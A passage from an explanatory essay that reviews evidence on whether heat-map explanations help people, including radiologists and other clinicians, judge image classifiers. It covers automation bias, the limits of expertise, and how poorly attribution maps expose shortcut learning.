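Ratings are also a poor substitute for testing what people can do. In Kares and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the three methods, although performance did. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their understanding of the explanations between "fair" and "good", then lowered the rating after learning how they had scored. They still valued explanations. On average, they said they would give them up only for a classifier that was 6.2% more accurate in a low-risk setting such as bird identification, and 10.9% more accurate in a high-risk one such as self-driving cars.

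People can rate a heat map highly even when it doesn't help them catch the classifier's errors. They tend to like a map that is tidy and marks what they would have marked themselves, but to help them catch errors, a map has to look different when the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that heat maps often marked the main object whether or not the label was correct. People may give a neat patch on a dog's head a high rating each time, yet it gives them no reason to accept one breed name and reject another. Such a map can raise both $a$ and $b$ in the formula above, but readers have become better at telling correct labels from wrong ones only if the gap between $a$ and $b$ grows.

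Researchers still use ratings to support new methods. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks on adversarial images and smoothed their internal feature maps, which made the heat maps cleaner and more stable. In a study, 65 people rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. However, a reader who took the cleaner maps as a sign of a more accurate classifier would have been wrong. On one of the three image collections, the networks trained this way classified 66.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 96.3% for normally trained ones. Most of that loss came from the adversarial training, which made the networks somewhat harder to fool.

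### When heat maps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 experiments and interview studies that measured what people could do with heat maps of images. Of the 47 studies that had a comparison without explanations, 55% reported at least one benefit, 70% at least one case of no effect, and 30% at least one harm. These percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several results, and they don't measure the size of the effects.

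The task explained much of the variation:

| Task | Usual result with heat maps |
|---|---|
| Finding a fault or shortcut in a classifier | Better, with some exceptions |
| Learning how a classifier separates similar classes | Better, in two studies |
| Understanding why it confuses similar classes | No better |
| Working out which features affect its performance | Mixed |
| Classifying pictures oneself, easy or difficult | Usually no better, sometimes worse |
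| Learning to classify, with maps as feedback | Better |

Müller concludes that heat maps help when knowing where to look is enough to solve the task. A map can expose a shortcut in the background because the shortcut has its own location, but it cannot show how the ears of two kinds of fox differ. Heat maps have mostly helped people find faults that a map can make visible, and results were less favourable in tests where readers had not been told about the shortcuts.

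The effect of a heat map also depends on whether the classifier is right, and this works differently for different tasks. When people judged the classifier, maps helped mainly when it was wrong. Müller's explanation is that a strange map can correct people's assumption, seen in Yang and colleagues' experiment, that a classifier will answer as people would. Maps helped people classify the picture themselves only when the classifier was right, because a map for a wrong answer directs attention to the wrong evidence. A user who does not yet know whether the classifier is right therefore cannot tell whether the map is likely to help.

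Better-looking maps did not reliably improve results. In several studies, even badly distorted maps made little difference. In one, well-placed and easily understood maps led people to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong, which is consistent with convincing maps making people more likely to accept any prediction.

Some of the reported benefits rest on weak comparisons. Several studies compared people who had maps with random guessing, and even then people with maps did not beat guessing in every condition. Heat maps did worse than other kinds of explanation in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them, but researchers often designed those studies to show the advantages of a new method, which could bias the results against heat maps. Müller included studies regardless of quality, and only about half reported a statistical analysis.

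The review also leaves out experiments in which people had to find a target, such as a fracture, because those studies compared people given both the classifier's answer and a map with people given neither. Research on simpler visual cues has found that correct highlighting helps people find things, so heat maps might help too. How far any of these results apply to specialists is also uncertain, because only one of the 68 studies examined whether knowledge of the subject changes what readers get from a map.

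## What professional experience changes

Radiologists and machine-learning engineers might read heat maps better than the students and online workers in most of the experiments above, but for different reasons. Radiologists know what pneumonia looks like, where the edge of the heart lies and why a patient has a drain, which helps them judge whether a marked region ought to matter. Engineers are better placed to judge what the map can show at all, because they know that a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, that Grad-CAM drops the evidence against a class, and that the outline in a map may come from the picture rather than the classifier. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, and neither kind can replace the other.

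### Experience with the method

Data scientists use explanation tools to find faults in their own models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether they read the output critically by planting common faults in a dataset and watching 11 data scientists explore it with one of two explanation tools. They then surveyed 197 more. The tools drew bar charts and curves for a table of census data, not heat maps, though one of them, SHAP, can produce both.

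Many participants trusted the tools too much or used them for unsuitable purposes, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. People can evidently use such tools at work without knowing how the scores are computed. Krishna and colleagues found a similar problem in their study, where half of the people who ran into conflicting explanations at work fell back on personal rules of thumb. Neither study compared data scientists with people outside the field, so the data scientists may still have done better than beginners would have.

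### Automation bias and seniority

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Following a machine's advice is not in itself a bias, because a reader who is right 70% of the time is better off following a system that is right 85% of the time, unless the image contains evidence against the system's answer.

The bias can lead a reader to accept a false finding or miss a real one. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, illustrate the second case with a radiologist who uses a program that marks suspicious areas of mammograms with heat maps. During a busy session, the program marks nothing on one mammogram, and the radiologist signs it off as negative without looking closely and misses a small tumour.

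False alarms are a particular problem when a disease is rare. About 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm, a bulge in an artery of the brain. Suppose a program detects 90% of the people who have one and clears 90% of those who do not (invented but respectable figures). Among 1,000 people, it flags 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 98 of the 980 without. About 84% of its alarms are false, and someone has to recognise which ones.

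Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice considerably better than less experienced ones, but still got more than half of the cases with wrong advice wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion while seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, all groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced readers and 46% for very experienced ones.

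Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found a sharper difference. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. The software had put at least one false mark on half of the scans. The researchers first showed the readers five correct examples to build trust in the software, and told them to look at its marks before the original images. Readers then rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

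The table shows how often they gave a rating of 1 at the places where the software was wrong, and what share of the real aneurysms they found:

| Readers | Rated 1, without AI | Rated 1, with a false AI mark | Aneurysms found without AI | Aneurysms found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
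| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

The false marks also led inexperienced readers to recommend follow-up MRI scans for 21 healthy sections of artery instead of 9. But they also gained the most from the software, missing almost a third of the aneurysms without it and none with it. The unchanged figure for the most experienced group is encouraging, but with only three readers per level, it does not show that senior radiologists are unaffected by false marks.

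Doctors also do not always act on their own judgement. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up on a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

The mammography readers saw a suggested category, and the aneurysm readers saw marks on suspected aneurysms. Neither experiment used attribution maps, so both show how seniority affects a reader's response to an AI system's conclusion, not to an explanation of how the system reached it.

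### Heat maps from a biased classifier

A heat map might counteract automation bias by revealing a bad reason behind a confident answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

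They assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six further cases came with a classifier's predictions, three from an ordinary classifier and three from classifiers that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heat maps. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points:

| Classifier | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
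|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased classifier rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map from this classifier highlighting the bones, whose density reflects age, rather than the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

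Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers thought these maps were obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the classifier. The maps recovered only 2.3 of the lost percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have a modest benefit, but even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would do worse than with no AI.

These participants knew that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the collarbone, so a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation. They may have lacked knowledge of the method. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds did not know that an AI system could be systematically biased with respect to groups of patients. Someone unaware of this may take colour on the bones for an imprecise drawing instead of a sign that the classifier uses the wrong evidence. Another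 possibility is that participants settled on a diagnosis from the prediction and paid little attention to the map. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The participants were also not radiologists, and they answered a web survey instead of treating patients. Radiologists might have reacted more strongly to a map that left out the lungs. But participants were not under the time pressure of a ward, which would likely make automation bias worse, according to an editorial on the study.

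Conti and colleagues recommend explanations as one way to help radiologists make more informed use of AI. These results do not support relying on heat maps alone for that purpose, at least among hospital clinicians without special training.

### When an explanation makes trust easier

Explanations can also affect professionals without their noticing. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations pointed to an area of the X-ray, as a heat map does, while global ones showed similar images from earlier cases. The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. Each physician read eight cases with a simulated AI assistant that sometimes gave wrong advice.

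The kind of explanation affected both the physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the advice, even when they were unaware of it. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, says in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that local explanations led both radiologists and other physicians to trust the AI diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was correct. This saves time when the advice is good, but the marked area may also lead physicians to shorten the check that would have exposed an error.

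*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a comparison of textual and visual explanations for medical images, points to a reason why. Explanations improved participants' performance when good ones accompanied correct advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. But when the advice was wrong, a correct explanation misled people into agreeing with it. For example, a program might correctly mark a cloudy area of lung but attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is fluid from heart failure. A doctor who checks the marked area will find the cloudiness and may take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

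*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust AI and use it in practice if they found its results explainable or comprehensible. Such trust may be misplaced, because an unfaithful heat map can seem just as comprehensible as a faithful one. Explanations also do not always increase trust. Of the seven medical imaging studies in the review, four found a significant positive association between explanations and trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. Trust should fall when an explanation reveals a mistake, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, mentions studies in which clinicians did trust the AI less after seeing explanations of incorrect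 advice.

### Laypeople and doctors looking at skin

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on people with very different levels of medical knowledge. They first asked 623 laypeople to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. All participants who received AI help saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar pictures with the same label, or a written explanation from a large language model.

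Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without help, and the classifier was right about ten of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Shown in addition to prediction and confidence | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
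| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heat map made little difference beyond the prediction itself. The written explanation had a larger effect in both directions, because it told laypeople a convincing story that they could not check. Everyone gained overall only because the classifier was usually right. If $g$ is the gain when it is right and $l$ the loss when it is wrong, help does more good than harm only if the classifier's accuracy $r$ satisfies

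$$r\,g > (1-r)\,l, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

This threshold is 15.3/(9.5 + 15.3), or about 62%, for the heat map and between 61% and 63% for the other three rows. This calculation assumes that people would react to a worse classifier in the same way, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues then gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to look at photographs of skin diseases and type in up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas laypeople use the explanation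 to form an opinion.

This may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians who got almost nine in ten photographs wrong on their own could not have become much less accurate. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the classifier's different wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but their score would stay the same.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task avoids some of this problem. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the classifier was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and it was lower among people with more expertise in skin disease. But the measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. Someone who ignored the classifier and got 11.5% of the photographs right would have a $0.885^2 \approx 78\%$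 chance of being wrong on both of two misclassified photographs, and would then count as deferential. Students who know less about skin diseases will therefore look more deferential even if they trust the classifier no more than others do.

Heat maps may make doctors more confident in a diagnosis without making the diagnosis better. Grad-CAM heat maps raised the physicians' confidence slightly but significantly, by about 3 points, whereas the bare prediction did not. Accuracy rose most with the bare prediction, although the differences between explanations were not significant.

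In both groups, some participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's, and others saw the classifier's first. Final accuracy was the same, but more people tended to defer to the classifier when they saw its diagnosis first. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who did so rose by 19 percentage points. Readers in the aneurysm experiment also had to look at the software's marks first, which may have made automation bias stronger than it would be if radiologists read the scan first.

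### Experiments in which explanations helped professionals

Not all the results for specialists are discouraging. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in the brain. Each read 50 CT scans once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The trial has the same design and number of participants as *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), which appears to be an earlier version of the *Lancet Digital Health* paper.

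Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) would then be right about 88% of the time (odds of about 7.4 to 1). This figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations. But Gaube and colleagues also found that annotated advice made participants less likely to reject correct predictions and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

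Participants lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. This seems to contradict the work on automation bias, but different mixes of cases may explain much of the difference. The AI was correct on 80% of the scans, so participants had four times as many opportunities to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. Half of the scans in the aneurysm experiment contained a false mark, and half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came from a biased classifier, so misplaced trust reduced accuracy much more.

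Rejecting good advice was also the more common problem in *Calibrating Reliance*, which reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. Participants gave their own diagnosis first, and the AI's advice then improved average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Clinicians can therefore be too sceptical of one classifier and too trusting of another. An explanation that simply makes them more willing to accept advice will help with the first problem and worsen the second.

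In another experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians read X-rays with advice that was always correct. They were most accurate when the advice came with annotations and the label "AI", and physicians who were not radiologists benefited considerably more than radiologists. Less experienced readers have more to gain from being shown where to look. But because the advice was never wrong, the experiment cannot show how much they would have lost when an annotation pointed to the wrong place.

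Dermatologists have tested a more informative kind of explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system trained on 3,611 magnified skin images that 14 dermatologists had diagnosed, giving their reasons. The system looks for the characteristics that dermatologists use and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names these characteristics and outlines where it found them. In a study, 116 clinicians worked first alone, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. The explanations increased their trust and confidence.

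Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues followed this up with an eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024). Seventy-six dermatologists made significantly more accurate diagnoses with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (p = 0.013). Among the 61 who had rated their own experience with magnified skin images, the improvement barely correlated with that experience (−0.08).

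This success does not carry over directly to post-hoc heat maps. The dermatology system names a characteristic as well as marking a place, so the doctor does not have to guess what mattered there. It also bases its diagnosis on these characteristics, whereas a separate procedure generates a heat map after the classifier has produced its output.

A test with ordinary attribution maps had a less favourable result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans first without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map added to the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Since the map always came last, practice may also have contributed to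 this increase.

Results across medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The review includes anything the researchers described as an explanation, so these figures don't give a success rate for heat maps.

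Averages also hide differences within a profession. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* tested ten sonographers, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A classifier's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations, which were comparisons with typical examples rather than attribution maps, made them more confident, but some of them estimated the age less accurately with explanations than without. Ten people are too few to establish who benefits, but their results show that a hospital cannot assume every specialist will respond like the average one.

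### Whether experts are safe readers

Experts can often check an AI system's conclusion directly. If software marks a supposed aneurysm, an experienced neuroradiologist can look at the artery and recognise a harmless loop without knowing the software's reasons, because the evidence is in the scan. Seniority helped most in such cases, where an annotation can also keep a less experienced reader from overlooking something.

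When a radiologist uses a heat map to judge a classifier, the scan can show whether there is a tumour under the red patch, but not whether the classifier responded to the tumour. Ghassemi and colleagues call this the interpretability gap, and medical knowledge may make it harder to notice. An expert can probably give a more detailed and convincing reason for the classifier's output than a layperson can, without having any more evidence that the classifier used it.

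Interviews with radiologists support this concern. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used several kinds of explanation for a system that determines how far a cancer has spread. The kind that agreed best with clinical reasoning produced the strongest trust. Another kind helped them check individual lesions, and their confidence rose when it matched their own observations and fell when it exposed the system's errors. These readers did react to visible mistakes, but confirmation bias would also lead a reader to look for agreement with their own observations, and such agreement shows only that the explanation is plausible.

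An expert can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good classifier because its map marks something unfamiliar. Medical training covers the evidence that doctors use, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether an unexpected region contains useful evidence or a shortcut.

Subject knowledge therefore protects best against errors that are visible in medical terms, such as a mark on a healthy artery or colour outside the lungs, but only if the reader acts on what the map shows. Jabbour and colleagues' participants had the relevant medical knowledge but mostly did not act on what the maps showed. Teaching clinicians about AI in general may not be enough to correct this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. That trial did not test heat maps, and a course on a particular attribution method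 and its typical failures might work better. None of the experiments described here has compared radiologists who know how a heat map is computed with equally senior colleagues who do not.

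## Why a reassuring heat map can hide a shortcut

When a heat map highlights the lungs, as it should, a radiologist has some reason to trust the classifier. How strong that reason is depends on whether a Clever Hans classifier, one that relies on a shortcut, would have produced a different map. If the X-ray does not contain the shortcut, such a classifier may well have produced the same map.

In the worked example, the classifier gave the hospital tag a weight of 2. On an X-ray with the same lungs and diaphragm but no tag, the contributions are 1, −1 and 0. A sound classifier that differs only in giving the tag no weight produces the same contributions and therefore the same heat map. Plain gradient maps of the two classifiers would still differ, because they show the weights themselves. In a neural network this difference can also disappear, because the units that detect a tag may be inactive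 when there is none, and no gradient passes through an inactive unit.

Readers rarely limit their conclusions to the images they have seen. *ExSum* (2022), a paper on how people use explanations of single decisions, argues that readers always generalise from these explanations to the whole classifier. One can calculate how far a set of clean maps justifies this generalisation.

### What twenty clean maps are worth

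Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a classifier uses a shortcut, and that the shortcut would be an artefact (a tag, say, or a watermark) present in 5% of images. The reader inspects 20 random images with their heat maps and sees nothing wrong. Let $s$ be the initial suspicion, $q$ the share of images with the artefact, $d$ the chance that the reader notices the problem in an image that has it, and $n$ the number of images. If a sound classifier always gives clean maps, Bayes' rule gives

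$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid n \text{ clean maps}) = \frac{s\,(1-qd)^n}{s\,(1-qd)^n + (1-s)}$$

| Situation | Chance that a Clever Hans classifier passes | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reader always notices the artefact | 36% | 8% |
| Reader notices it half the time | 60% | 13% |
| Images come from a set without the artefact | 100% | 20% |

In the first row, the probability that none of the 20 images contains the artefact is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The reader would have to inspect 59 images for a 95% chance that at least one contains it. In the last row, the reader learns nothing about the shortcut, however many images they inspect.

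An artefact rate of 5% is not unusually low. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, list how often some real artefacts occur in the training images of the class they are associated with. The last two columns follow from those rates:

| Class and artefact | Share of the class | Chance that 20 images of the class contain none | Images needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
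|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless moles with a coloured patch beside them | 1.5% | 74% | 199 |
| Mountain bikes in a grey frame | 2.8% | 57% | 106 |
| Cartons with a watermark and web address | 43.8% | about 0.001% | 6 |

A reader glancing through the images would probably notice the watermark on the cartons but miss the coloured patches on the skin images. The skin images cover eight diagnoses, so a reader who doesn't know which one is affected would need to look at 199 images of each, or 1,592 in all.

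Assuming that the reader notices the artefact half the time is also optimistic, because it treats every image as an independent chance to notice it. A reader may instead overlook a certain kind of artefact every time. If there is an even chance of that, the suspicion cannot fall below 11%, no matter how many clean maps the reader sees. Some cues are invisible to all readers. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that networks can tell a patient's sex and race from a brain MRI scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features needed to do so reliably. Even if a heat map marked the right place on such a scan, the reader would see nothing suspicious there.

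The calculation also assumes that heat maps don't mark an artefact when the classifier doesn't use it. But Clark and colleagues found that heat maps marked a watermark even for networks trained without one. If a map marks an artefact whether or not the classifier uses it, twenty clean maps show only that the artefact was missing from those twenty images, and the estimated probability of a shortcut stays at 20%.

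High test accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because validation data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*). A Clever Hans classifier that has also learned the proper features can score well even on images without the artefact, and its accuracy falls only when the artefact appears with the wrong class.

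### An experiment with known and unknown shortcuts

Heat maps have exposed shortcuts, which seems to conflict with these figures. Some of the researchers behind the randomisation test suggested that these successes mostly involved shortcuts that somebody already suspected. In the husky experiment, for example, 12 of the 27 students had named snow before they saw any explanation. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also work for unknown shortcuts, which the reader neither suspects nor has heard of.

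They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten dog breeds. For each task, they added a shortcut, either a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class only. The tag and stripes are easy to see, but the blur is hard to notice.

To make sure that a network had really learned the shortcut, they used an intervention test. They took images without the shortcut that the network did not assign to the affected class $j$, added the shortcut, and counted how often the answer changed to $j$:

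$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(\text{answer with shortcut} = j \,\bigm|\, \text{answer without shortcut} \neq j\bigr)$$

A network counted as a Clever Hans classifier if it scored above 0.85, and as sound only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. This test is far more decisive than any heat map in the study, but researchers can run it only on shortcuts they have thought of.

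The researchers then compared heat maps in three ways:

- The *known-shortcut measure* is the similarity between a Clever Hans network's map of an image with the shortcut and an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. A high value means that someone who looks for the shortcut can find it.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* is the similarity between the maps of a Clever Hans network and a sound one for images without the shortcut. A high value means that nothing in the map would alert a reader who has only such images.
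- The *false-alarm measure* is the similarity between the two networks' maps for images with the shortcut. A high value means that a sound network's map can look as guilty as a Clever Hans network's.

They computed similarity with the structural similarity index, which contains the factor that Binder and colleagues criticised in the randomisation test. By the rule of thumb they adopted, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

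| Method | Known, tag | Known, blur | Concern, tag | Concern, blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag and the stripes fairly well. The maps did not mark the blur, even though the networks demonstrably relied on it. On the other two tasks, the known-shortcut measure for blur never exceeded 0.35. A reader who suspects blur and looks for it in a heat map will therefore probably miss it.

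Guided backpropagation marked the tag best, but it was also the most prone to false alarms. A further measure shows how serious false alarms are. Adebayo and colleagues compared the sound networks' maps of tagged images with the ideal map that marks only the tag. The table sets these values beside those of the Clever Hans networks:

| Method | Hand: Clever Hans / sound | Knee: Clever Hans / sound | Dogs: Clever Hans / sound |
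|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the maps highlight the tag almost equally strongly whether or not the network uses it. With plain gradients, they even highlight it slightly more for the networks that don't use it. The maps may look alike partly because they share large blank areas, but the small differences fit Clark and colleagues' watermark results.

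The values for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the tag or the stripes to someone who has only images without them. But for every method except guided backpropagation, the cause-for-concern values for the tag lie between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale or just above it. The maps of the two networks therefore differed, but a reader could learn something from this only if they differed more than the maps of two sound networks trained from different starting points. In that case the maps contained a warning, though perhaps not one that a person could recognise.

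### Concepts and training examples

The same study tested two kinds of explanation that are not heat maps. One of them, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that show the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal representations of these images from those of other images. This gives a direction in the network's internal space, and TCAV calculates how the class score changes along it. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the joints and bones that radiologists examine to judge a child's age.

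TCAV can test for a shortcut only if the user thinks of it first. When the researchers supplied "tag" or "stripe" as a concept, TCAV showed that the Clever Hans networks depended on it, and it seemed less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. It failed for the blur. When they supplied only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of the Clever Hans and sound networks. This does not prove that there was no difference, but a radiologist reading the scores would have had little evidence of a shortcut.

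A related method, ACE, is meant to remove this requirement by cutting images into segments and using the segments as candidate concepts. In Adebayo and colleagues' analysis, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by how much each one influenced the network's performance on a given test image. If the network relies on tags and the test image has one, more of the top-ranked training images have tags too. This worked for all three shortcuts, but again only if the reader chose a test image with the shortcut. A common quality score for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. That score improved for the Clever Hans networks, so someone who relied on it would have found the bad classifier more convincing.

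### Were the explanations ineffective for people?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess networks for recognising dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and left the other group unaware of them. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

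| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Clever Hans, not warned | Clever Hans, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that none of the explanations led people to conclusively reject the bad network without a warning. When people were warned, only TCAV did so, and only for the visible shortcuts.

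Even without a warning, SmoothGrad heat maps made people more doubtful about the Clever Hans network, so "ineffective" is too strong a word. People who saw only predictions gave that network a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad the median fell to 3, a statistically significant difference, while the sound network's rating stayed at 4. TCAV had the same effect. The training examples lowered both ratings to 3, which looks more like general doubt.

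But a median of 3 also means that at least half of the participants did not judge against a network that relied on a shortcut. That is an inadequate safeguard before a classifier is used in a hospital. "Unreliable" would describe this result better than "ineffective", which fits the blur, since the maps did not mark it at all. The medians are also coarse. Among participants who were warned but saw no explanations, the Clever Hans network got a higher rating than the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance.

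### A warning that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' measures show. They first tested the measures on artificial explanations. Heat maps of pure noise got a cause-for-concern value of 0.996, although Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. A likely reason for the contradiction is that the factor in the similarity formula is close to 1, whatever the maps contain, if the values in both maps are small compared with the constant $C_2$. The result can therefore depend on how one scales the maps.

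Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which classifies each heat map as coming from a Clever Hans network or a sound one. Its accuracy shows how well the maps distinguish the two kinds of network, with 50% no better than guessing. For each of three artefacts (a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks of each kind to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier on the maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the maps from the other 30.

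The table shows its accuracy for integrated-gradients maps of images without the artefact. The two datasets are dSprites, which has flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which has solid objects in coloured rooms.

| Artefact | dSprites, affected class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, affected class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 83.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 90.1% | 68.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
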